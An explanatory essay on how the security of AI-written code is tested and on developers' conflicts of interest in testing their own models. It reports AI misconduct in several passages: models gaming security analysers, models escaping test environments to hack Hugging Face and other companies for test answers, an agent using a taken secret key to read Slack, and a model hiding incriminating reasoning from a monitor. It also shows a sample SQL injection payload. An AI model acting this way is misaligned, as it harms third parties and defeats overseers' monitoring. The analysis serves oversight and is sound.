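# Conflicts of interest when AI developers test the security of the code their models write

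## How the security of AI-written code is tested, and who tests it

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. AI developers, the companies that train and sell these models, also publish most of the evidence about how safe the models are. Some now sell tools that check generated code for security flaws, which are defects that let someone read, change or disrupt what they should not. A developer that tests its own model's code has a financial interest in the result. How much that matters depends partly on what a security test can establish, because a tester has more influence over the result when the measurement is imprecise.

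Estimates of how much code AI now writes vary with what people count. In a survey of over 15,000 professional programmers, reported in JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents said that AI agents (models that edit files and run commands with little supervision) had written an average of about 47% of their work code in full. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. More than 40% of those in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, as Rojas reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). The true share is at least that high, since GitHub can only count the agents it detects, but a pull request can be one line or ten thousand, so the figure doesn't measure the share of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from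 Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that pull requests traceable to AI contained 22.5% of the lines submitted to 1,152 projects in the second quarter of 2026, though its method misses anything a programmer copied from a chatbot. A quarter to a half seems a fair estimate of AI's share of code in mid-2026, with some companies well above it. Google's chief executive put the company's share at 75% in April, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

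### A function that works and lets an attacker in

The function below, a variant of one in *Secure coding for web applications* (2025), checks a login. It searches a database table for a row with a matching name and password, and returns true if it finds one.

```python
def login(db, name, password):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
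    return db.execute(query).fetchone() is not None
```

The function builds its query in SQL, the language most databases use, by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, with quotation marks around it. A functional test checks that code does what somebody asked for. If Alice's password is `tulip`, the test would check that the function returns true for `alice` with `tulip` and false for `alice` with `rose`, and the function would pass.

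Now an attacker types `alice' --` as the name and `x` as the password. The database receives this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The quotation mark after `alice` closes the name early. Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password condition. It finds Alice's row and the attacker gets into Alice's account. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of security flaw. The repair is short:

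```python
def login(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, password)).fetchone() is not None
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the values separately and never reads them as SQL, so `alice' --` becomes an odd name that nobody has. The functional test gives the same result for both versions. (A customer called O'Brien would have crashed the unsafe one, so functional tests do sometimes stumble on a security flaw, but nobody should count on it.)

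The repaired function still has a flaw. It compares the typed password directly with the one in the table, so the table must store passwords in readable form, and anyone who steals it can read them all. The function would still pass a test for SQL injection.

AI models write both safe SQL queries, which use placeholders for values, and unsafe ones, which paste the values in. On an SQL injection task in *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), some output used placeholders, and some worked correctly but pasted the values in. Training data may be part of the reason. In one example from *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), a small model trained on unfiltered code wrote an unsafe query, while its counterpart trained on secure code used placeholders.

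When a flaw is less well known, code that works can still be far from secure. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs written by Kimi-2.6, a Chinese model, to reassemble fragmented data. All three passed every public test. Of the attacks with a clear outcome, 8 of 9 succeeded against each of two programs, and 6 of 7 succeeded against the third. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions included a rule about overlaps. The public tests rewarded programs for reassembling data correctly, but never for refusing to reassemble it.

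A security test alone would be no better than a functional test alone. A login function that always returned false would resist every injection, but no one could log in. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) warns that models asked for secure code sometimes remove logic that the task requires. Researchers therefore increasingly run both kinds of test on the same program. In an early measurement of security in 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, as Kadam recounts in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

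### Three ways of testing

Static analysis, in which software examines code without running it, is the method that requires the fewest resources. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes three common tools. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and checks the tree. Semgrep matches the code against written rules. CodeQL loads the code into a database and follows data from one function to the next, so it can detect when a visitor's input in one place ends up in a query in another.

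Static analysis tools are often wrong about whether code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two tools' verdicts on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with those of trained reviewers. The reviewers found 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep passed 60%. The totals nearly matched because Semgrep's errors canceled out. It caught only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of its alarms were false, so it missed roughly 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and passed 80% of the whole set. A tester could therefore report the same code as 60% or 80% secure, depending on the tool, without falsifying anything.

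A clean scan is also weak evidence that an attack would fail. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examined 654 Python programs in which the scanners Bandit and Semgrep had reported nothing. An AI model looked for suspected flaws, then wrote attacks and ran them in isolation. The attacks fully or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 programs, about one in seven. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary software, because the programs came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code. The same small model also identified the suspected flaws and judged the attacks, so its blind spots probably affect the whole result. But some of the flaws it confirmed most often, such as predictable random numbers, belonged to classes that neither scanner had flagged at all.

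Running an attack gives more conclusive evidence. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing back ends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and handle the data. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark starts each generated program in a sealed environment, runs functional tests on it, then launches attacks that security experts wrote in advance. Some attacks use only the program's public interface, as `alice' --` does. Others look for problems such as badly stored passwords in the files and databases the program leaves behind, and an attack of this kind could catch the flaw that remains in the repaired login function.

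A successful attack shows that a program is insecure, without the risk of a false alarm, but a program that survives every attack may still have weaknesses that the attacks missed. BaxBench tests each application for 3.3 classes of weakness on average and covers 13 in all, a small part of the CWE list. The share of programs that survive is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that running a program can leave some paths through its code unexplored.

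Expert-written attacks take labour, but public software projects already contain a partial substitute, because programmers who fix a security flaw often add a test that would have caught it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks, from such fixes. For each task, they took the version of the project from before the fix and had an AI agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent wrote a request for the feature that didn't mention security. The model under test then writes the feature from scratch, and hidden functional and security tests check the result. To validate the tests, the researchers ran them on three versions of the project. Both sets had to fail when the feature was missing. The flawed version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

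Hidden tests can include few that check security. The average SusVibes task has 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Hidden tests can also fail safe code. *AuraForge* (2026) gives an example from NocoBase, a tool for building applications without programming, which once had an SQL injection flaw. The project's own tests required the exact query text of the historical fix, so four safe alternatives failed. All four passed a replacement test that planted a secret in another table and tried to read it with a crafted key. Zhao and colleagues anticipated this problem in SusVibes by having people check every security test and rewrite those tied to one particular fix.

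Memorisation is harder to rule out because the fixes are public, so a model may reproduce one from its training data instead of working it out. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of functional tasks, in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated", as Kadam notes.

None of these methods can show that a program has no flaws left. An attack or a hidden test tries particular inputs, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. Static analysis can in principle reason about every path through a program, but only for dangers that somebody has described to it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* traces errors in even mature analysers to their fixed lists of where untrusted data enters a program and where it can do harm. Human review has the same limit in practice. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program only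 for the one weakness class that its task targeted, so some of their "secure" 61% may well contain other flaws. (A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, though only for properties that someone has stated precisely.)

When a tester reports no flaws, readers can't tell from that result alone whether the code had none or the search wasn't thorough enough to find them. They need to know what the tester looked for and how thoroughly, and they often have to trust the tester's own account of this.

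### Who does the testing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, distinguishes evaluators by their ties to the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, a contractor tests it for the developer. Third-party evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and the report describes them as independent, more numerous and more varied in background. It also recommends disclosing how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to publish. Freedom to publish is important in security testing because an outsider who isn't allowed to publish bad results adds little to what the developer chose to reveal.

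Outsiders can test generated code more easily than many other things about a model. Anyone with access can request a program and attack it on their own computer. Vero and colleagues tested 11 models from six providers. Before a model's release, though, only the developer and the people it invites can test its code. After release, the developer's terms of service may still restrict testing. Bommasani and colleagues found that these terms often prohibit safety research, and that researchers who go ahead risk a ban or legal action.

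Testers with no tie to the developer can still have a stake in the results. Veracode, which published the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), sells tools for finding security flaws, so poor results for the models are good for its business. The report advises firms to verify AI-written code as part of their daily work.

A developer first tests its model's code during training, when automated checks score the code and the scores shape what the model learns. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that benchmarks often measure only whether code works, which may encourage developers to put security second. Adding a single automated security score does not easily solve this, because models learn to game it. Kadam's review of 628 studies found that models produced fixes that satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers, and in some cases wrote trivial code. A related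 problem appears when a finished model revises its code against functional tests. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacks on web-protocol programs written by the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with, and 42% when it had tests and its code passed them all.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests. The developer largely decides which security tests to run, which tools score them and which results to include. After release, some developers assess their models' code again through review tools they sell to customers.

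At each of these stages the developer has a conflict of interest, meaning that it gains more from one result than from another. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside without anyone having to show that the ruling would have been biased. A conflict of interest and bias can each occur without the other. A developer that gains from a good score may still publish an accurate one, and a disinterested academic who had scored Firouzi and Ghafari's programs with CodeQL alone would have reported that 80% were secure instead of 61%.

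Contracts and revenue are enough to establish a conflict of interest. Showing bias requires a comparison in which people with and without a stake in the results test the same model on the same tasks, using the same scoring tools and the same harness (the program that gives a model its files, tools and instructions). If any of those differ, a gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's may come from the set-up.

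## Why showing safe code can pay a developer better than finding every flaw

A developer that tests its own model's code pays for all of the testing but receives only part of the benefit, because users bear most of the losses when the code is flawed. Critics of self-evaluation can make their case on that alone, without assuming that anyone lies about results. A flaw found before release takes up the developer's time and, if published, brings worse press. Buyers can judge how quickly a model produces working code far more easily than whether that code is secure. If all of this is true, an honest company acting in its own interest will look for fewer flaws than its customers want and will tend to publish figures that make its model look good.

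### Who pays when generated code fails

The developers' own contracts are the strongest evidence for this argument. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that use its models, customers receive output "as is", with no warranty. They must judge whether it suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and lost data. Suppose a firm paid $30,000 in a year, and an attacker then used a flaw in generated code to do $2 million of damage. Even if the firm had a valid claim, it could recover at most 1.5% of its loss.

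Individuals get similar terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) disclaim any warranty of security and cap liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. They also cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when people use it through a personal plan. Users agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over products they build with the service. So if a flaw in a hobbyist's app exposed other people's data and those people sued Anthropic, the hobbyist could owe Anthropic its legal costs.

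OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside Europe, cap its liability at 12 months' payments or $100, so someone on a free plan could recover $100 at most. OpenAI also declines to promise that content "will be secure", although the phrase probably refers to stored data, not code quality. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output and capped liability at 12 months' payments, with exceptions that included gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports the same cap in the version dated January 2026. Google's general terms for its programming interfaces (2021) cap liability at six months' payments. In its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google tells users to use discretion before relying on generated content, "including code".

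All of these limits apply only as far as the law permits, and they bind the customer but not the people whose data the customer loses. The terms are good evidence of who bears the loss, but most software companies disclaim liability in much the same way, so the terms don't show that AI developers are especially evasive.

Developers do protect some customers against one kind of claim about their models' output, which is that it infringes intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend its commercial customers against such claims, and its usual cap doesn't apply to that promise. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a similar promise for API and enterprise customers. The clause on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers licences but not security. A developer could in principle offer customers the same protection against security flaws, at a price. One legitimate reason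 not to is that the developer would be paying for some customers' carelessness, since the damage from a flaw depends heavily on whether the customer reviewed the code, where they run it and what data they let it reach.

### What a flaw costs the developer that finds it

A model that writes insecure code usually repeats the same flaws. For example, it might tend to paste visitors' input into SQL queries when it works in a particular programming framework, and it will then do so for thousands of customers. A developer that discovers such a flaw before release can train the model further, report the flaw in the system card, or release the model and say nothing. Further training delays the release while rivals keep selling, and a frank report gives those rivals a number to quote against the developer.

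If nobody discovers the habit before release, the harm comes later and mostly affects other people. Each break-in happens in a customer's program, after a programmer accepted the code, and investigators may never trace the flaw back to the model. The developer therefore compares a definite loss now with a share of an uncertain loss later. Outsiders can only guess at the size of either loss, so this step of the argument is plausible but has little data behind it.

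The claim about buyers has a little more support. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), companies compete on "time to working code", and people post about how fast they built an application, not about the flaws in it. Veracode has a stake in the matter and gives no figures on what buyers look for, but its claim fits how people try out software. A buyer can see within a minute that a login page works by typing in a name and a password. Both the unsafe login function in the previous section and the safe one would pass that check.

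### When to stop looking

An invented example shows how these payoffs affect how much a developer tests. Suppose a model has 100 flawed habits, and that after *e* days of testing the developer has found 100(1 − exp(−*e*/10)) of them. The easy ones come first, so the developer finds nearly 10 on the first day, about 4 on the tenth, and about 0.5 on the thirtieth. Each day of testing costs $5,000.

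After *e* days, the developer finds 10 exp(−*e*/10) flaws per day. If each flaw found is worth *v* dollars, testing pays for itself as long as *v* times that rate exceeds $5,000. The developer should stop when the two are equal, at *e* = 10 ln(*v*/500), when 50,000/*v* flaws remain.

| Value of each find | Testing stops after | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (value to everyone, including users) | 36.9 days | 97.5 | 2.5 |
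| $2,000 (value to the developer) | 13.9 days | 75 | 25 |
| $500 (value to the developer after bad publicity) | 0 days | 0 | 100 |

Extending testing from 13.9 days to 36.9 would cost about $115,000 and prevent losses of $450,000. Only $45,000 of that benefit would reach the developer, leaving it about $70,000 worse off than if it had stopped. This can happen without anyone at the company concealing anything, because a manager who asks whether another month of testing would pay for itself will correctly be told that it would not.

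In the last row, each flaw found also costs the developer $1,500 in bad publicity. The first full day of testing would find 9.5 flaws, which would then be worth about $4,760 to the developer. That is less than the day costs, so the developer would not test at all.

This last result holds only if the flaws a developer finds become public. A developer that can quietly train a habit out of its model avoids the publicity and keeps the full $2,000. A transparency rule that made developers publish every flaw they found, but didn't require a minimum amount of testing, could therefore lead them to test less.

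### Choosing among honest tests

After testing, a developer decides which results to publish, and it can mislead readers using only true numbers. Suppose, in another invented example, that 60% of the code a model writes is secure and the developer has five equally valid tests. Each test is accurate on average, but the particular tasks it contains give its score a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The errors are independent and normally distributed.

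Each of these tests gives the right answer on average, but the best of the five tends to be too high. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about 5.8 points, so a developer that publishes its best result will report 65.8% on average. It will report less than 60% only if all five tests come out below 60%, which happens one time in 32.

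A bias of this size can easily reverse a comparison. Suppose two developers have equally secure models. One runs a single test and publishes the score, while the other runs five and publishes the best. Each of the six scores is equally likely to be the highest, and five belong to the second developer, so its model will look more secure five times out of six.

The selection need not be deliberate. After a disappointing score, a team will look for faults in the set-up, such as a time limit that was too short or a tool that failed to load, and run the test again. It has less reason to look after a good score. Over time, teams correct more of the errors that lowered scores than of those that raised them.

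Real tests are rarely independent, since many use the same scanners or cover the same weakness classes, and this reduces the effect. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average gain from publishing the best score would fall to about 4.1 points. But a spread of 5 points may be modest. Firouzi and Ghafari's two scanners passed 60% and 80% of the same programs, though the scanners weren't equally valid, because one missed many more flaws.

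Publishing the average of all five scores would remove the bias, as would naming one test in advance and publishing its score, whatever it was. Readers could even correct the figure themselves if they knew it was the best of five, but they can't do so from a single number with no record of the other tests.

### What silence should tell a buyer

A sceptical buyer might distrust any developer that publishes little. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) examine when such distrust is enough to defeat concealment. Buyers in Milgrom's model assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product, so hiding bad news gains the seller nothing.

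Suppose many developers have models that score anywhere from 0 to 100 on a security test, with every score equally likely. Each developer knows its score and can publish it or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If they all kept quiet, buyers would expect a score of 50 from each, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining developers would then average 25, so every developer above 25 would gain by publishing too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

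Grossman extended the idea to warranties. A seller who knows that a product is good can promise, at little expected cost, to pay if it fails, so buyers can take a refusal as a sign that the product is bad. By that logic, the disclaimers in AI developers' contracts should worry buyers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all decline to warrant that their models' code is secure, so the disclaimers don't help buyers choose between them. Even a developer with an excellent model has a reason to refuse a warranty, because customers may be careless.

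The argument from silence works only if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. He considered managers who may or may not have received information about their company, and investors who can't tell whether they have. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

Suppose, in the example above, that a quarter of the developers never ran the test. Developers that scored above 33.3 now publish their results and the rest stay silent, and none would gain by changing its choice. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and their models would average 50 if tested. The other half ran it and averaged 16.7. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect a score of 33.3 from any silent developer, and a developer that scored 25 does better by staying silent. A third of the developers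 that ran the test benefit from hiding their results in this way. If half of all developers had never run the test, the threshold for publishing would rise to about 41.

Security testing of generated code is much closer to Dye's situation than to Grossman's and Milgrom's. A developer can choose from dozens of benchmarks, scanners and programming languages, and a buyer can't see which ones it tried. If a system card has no result for web applications, the developer may have got a bad result or may never have tested them. The condition that sellers can't fake a result also holds only in a narrow sense, because a developer can run five tests and publish only the best score without faking anything.

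*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), published in August, makes a related argument about what the public can't know. Andrew Freedman runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. They write about a series of hacking incidents, not flaws in generated code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then went through its own records and found that, some months before, a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment access to the internet, and that Anthropic's models had hacked three other companies from there.

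Freedman and Hadfield credit both companies for disclosing the incidents, but object that the public knows about them only because the companies chose to disclose them. The companies that build the models also evaluate them, and decide which failures matter and what to tell outsiders. Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which licensed outside organisations would check whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

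The incidents support this argument only in part. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion on its own, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping it quiet. Anthropic disclosed its incidents soon after OpenAI did, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict, because a company's silence looks suspicious once a rival has admitted to a problem. But Anthropic had not detected its incidents when they happened, and a duty to disclose would have made no difference until it knew about them. The stopping example implies the same about code. What a developer can report depends on how hard it looked, and an outsider who checks only the report can't tell how hard that was.

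The argument applies best to generated code before the model is released, when customers can rely only on the developer's claims. After release, outsiders can test the code themselves.

### Effort follows the score

Even a developer that published every result would have to decide what to work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in a 1991 paper about employees who divide their effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect what the test doesn't cover. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer can do better by paying a fixed wage instead.

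AI developers measure their models' coding ability with functional tests, which run automatically, give a clear pass or fail, and produce results that buyers care about. Work on security takes researchers' time and computing power that could go toward improving those results. Models will therefore probably improve faster at writing code that works than at writing code that resists attack.

Veracode's figures have roughly this shape. Its researchers gave more than 150 models the same 80 short programming tasks without mentioning security, and scanned the results. Since 2023, the share of output with valid syntax has risen from about 50% to 95%. The share without the flaws that the scanner was looking for has stayed between 45% and 55%. (Valid syntax is a low bar: it means that the code compiles, not that it does what the user wanted.)

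Incentives can't be the whole explanation, however. In the same tests, models avoided SQL injection in 82% of the relevant tasks but cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers, in only 15%. Developers had much the same commercial reasons to prevent both. Veracode suggests cross-site scripting is harder to prevent because the model must follow a visitor's input through many lines of code, and it also blames the old, insecure code in training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored 70–72% when they used extended reasoning, working through a problem step by step before answering, so security can improve as a by-product of better general ability. Newer models have since replaced the ones Veracode tested, which date from spring 2026 or earlier.

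Developers could make security part of the measured work, which would help with the weakness classes included in the score. Veracode's test covers four of the hundreds in the CWE list. A developer under pressure to do well on it would have good reason to concentrate on those four and neglect the rest, and its rising score would then become an increasingly poor measure of the overall security of its model's code.

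### How much depends on the buyers

The stopping example turns out so badly because it assumes that a find is worth only a tenth as much to the developer as to everyone together. The developer's share depends mostly on how buyers react to flaws. Suppose that outsiders would eventually expose two in five of the flaws that remained in the model, and that each exposure would cost the developer $20,000 in lost sales. Finding a flaw first would then be worth an extra $8,000 to the developer, or $10,000 in all. The developer would test for 30 days and find 95 flaws, close to the 97.5 that would be best for everyone. Self-interest could therefore produce nearly enough testing if buyers noticed a fair number of the flaws and took their money elsewhere when they did.

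Cheaper testing would help as well. If a day of testing cost $500 instead of $5,000, a developer that valued each find at $2,000 would test for 36.9 days and find 97.5 flaws. Automation may well be lowering costs. But if a developer expects each find to do it more harm than good, even free testing isn't worthwhile for it. The example also leaves out employees who care about security for its own sake, who may matter a good deal in practice.

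In the selection example, the case against self-evaluation is strongest when buyers care enough about security to compare published scores but can't check them. A developer would have little reason to pick out a flattering score if buyers ignored security, and the score wouldn't fool buyers who could see for themselves how secure the code was. When buyers have to rely on published scores, growing demand for secure code could reward good scores more than it rewards secure code.

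Buyers differ greatly in how well they can judge the security of a model's code. A bank with its own security team can attack the code before it signs a contract and press the developer for improvements. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to build an online store will probably see only that the store works.

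## The case for letting developers test their own models' code

The dispute is over whether buyers and governments can rely on developers' tests of their own models without an outside check. Hardly anyone thinks developers should stop running these tests. The case for relying on them is that a developer knows its model better than any outsider could, loses sales if programmers distrust the model's code, and can retrain the model when a test finds something wrong. Developers have also published results that made them look bad, which is some evidence that they don't publish only what helps them.

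### What only the developer can see

To learn how a model behaves in ordinary use, a developer can draw on records of real tasks, while an outsider has to invent tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with a released model, deleting the model's last reply, and having an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders count how often the new replies go wrong, which gives OpenAI a forecast it can check after release.

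The forecasts are useful but uneven. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Their method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. But it underestimated the rate of one fault in GPT-5.4 by a factor of about 20.

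OpenAI used the same method on its coding agent, Codex, before it released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the final turn in the normal Codex harness. Repeating old commands on live systems could have done damage, so another model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a model pairs of original and simulated records and asked which was real. The model chose Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't distinguish them.

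An automated monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol received 73, and neither received a 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

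The replay measured misconduct by the agent, not security flaws in the code it wrote, but the same design would suit testing for security flaws. A developer could replay real requests for code, then run scanners and attacks on the new model's code. The developer would then learn before release how secure that code was on the tasks customers set.

A developer's large private records matter most when the failure is rare. Astra's flags came to 0.063% of tasks and Sol's to 0.135%, so an outsider with 1,000 tasks would have expected about one flag from each and couldn't have said which model behaved better. Ordinary security flaws are far more common. If half of a model's programs are insecure, 400 tasks are enough to measure the rate to within about five percentage points, so an outsider with a decent set of public tasks is at little disadvantage in measuring common flaws. The developer's records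 would help more with flaws that are rare or that appear only in large and unusual projects.

The Astra result also calls for caution. The monitor judged misconduct by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra writing down less evidence of misconduct, rather than from less misconduct. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although the gap in flags was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded those tasks. Readers know about these problems because OpenAI disclosed them, but they can't rerun the replay to measure their effect.

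One reply to the argument from knowledge is that the developer could share what it knows with outsiders. Even with only public data, an outsider can make forecasts, though less accurate ones. When OpenAI based its forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent records. The developer also chooses how much time and access to give outsiders. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. It said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

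Outsiders can also think of tests that the developer didn't. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a decoy system that OpenAI had planted outside the assigned task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a simulated hacking exercise that seemed to have an internet connection by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With clearer instructions, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it's hard to know what it would do on the real internet. Still, a buyer who had seen only the decoy test would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

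### Does distrust cost developers sales?

The stopping example in the previous section had a bad outcome because the developer gained so little from each flaw it found. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, by the research firm Forrester, gives a reason to think that a developer gains more. It discusses a tool for finding security flaws that Anthropic announced on 20 February 2026. Forrester's analysts doubt that Anthropic wants to take over the market for such tools. They think Anthropic sees distrust of generated code as an obstacle to the adoption of Claude Code, and released the tool to reduce that distrust. On this view, a developer that fixes flaws is protecting its main product.

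This is the analysts' reading of Anthropic's motives, and they give no sales figures to support it. Surveys of buyers offer a little support. In November 2025, the consultancy BCG asked about 500 technology chiefs how they choose AI tools for software work. Its *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025) reports that they put performance first and security second for coding tools. But "security" could easily have meant the safety of the company's own data rather than whether the tool writes secure code. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 57 employees at one technology company. They valued correctness most, though the sales division put particular weight on security.

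What programmers do is less encouraging for Forrester's argument. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of them used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year before, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%, as The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) recounts. If distrust were a strong brake on adoption, those two figures probably wouldn't have risen together. (Adoption might have grown even faster without the distrust, and accuracy isn't the same as security, so this is only weak evidence.)

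Concern about security does not reliably lead to action either. Sonar's *Managing the tricky relationship between AI and code security* reports that 44% of programmers were concerned about severe security flaws in AI-written code, but only 37% of organisations had become more rigorous about code security because of AI. Sonar sells code-scanning tools, so it stands to gain if the other organisations become more rigorous. *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that nearly all development teams used AI coding tools, but only 30% had full governance for them.

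A technology chief can rank security highly in a survey without letting it affect what the firm buys. Cases in which a firm tried a tool and rejected it over insecure code would be much better evidence, but public examples are hard to find. In BCG's survey, about 18% of respondents had evaluated Claude Code and would not buy it, but the chart doesn't show why. The same survey suggests that buyers could act on security, since firms had deployed an average of 2.8 coding tools and could move work between them. However, 62% preferred established vendors or ones they already used, and 70% called switching costs a top challenge in choosing a coding tool.

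Forrester's argument has another weakness, which better survey data wouldn't fix. A developer loses sales when buyers distrust its code, but it can win back their trust without making the code much more secure, perhaps with a good score in a system card or a review tool that visibly catches a few flaws. Fixing the model's habits is the better remedy, but it may be more expensive, and most buyers can't tell which the developer has done. If commercial pressure were working well, the code itself should be getting more secure, yet *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Veracode's average pass rate for security had been stuck at 56% for a year.

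### Publishing bad news

The strongest evidence for trusting developers is probably that they have published embarrassing results. In December 2023 Meta published CyberSecEval, a test of how often models write insecure code, along with poor scores for its own models. The test, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), used a detector to find insecure lines in public code. The detector had 189 static analysis rules covering 50 weakness classes in eight programming languages. For some of the insecure lines, the model under test received the ten lines that came before and had to continue the code. For others, it received a written request that a model had generated from the surrounding code. The model under test passed if the detector found no insecure practice in what it wrote.

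A large version of Code Llama, Meta's own coding model, passed 75% of the time. Across seven models from Meta and OpenAI, 30% of suggestions were insecure on average, and models that were better at coding tended to do worse. Bhatt and colleagues also checked the detector by hand and found that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure and that it caught 79% of the insecure code. If those rates hold for Code Llama, about 30% of its output was insecure, rather than the 25% that the detector flagged (0.25 × 0.96 / 0.79). Readers can make this correction only because Meta published the detector's error rates along with the scores.

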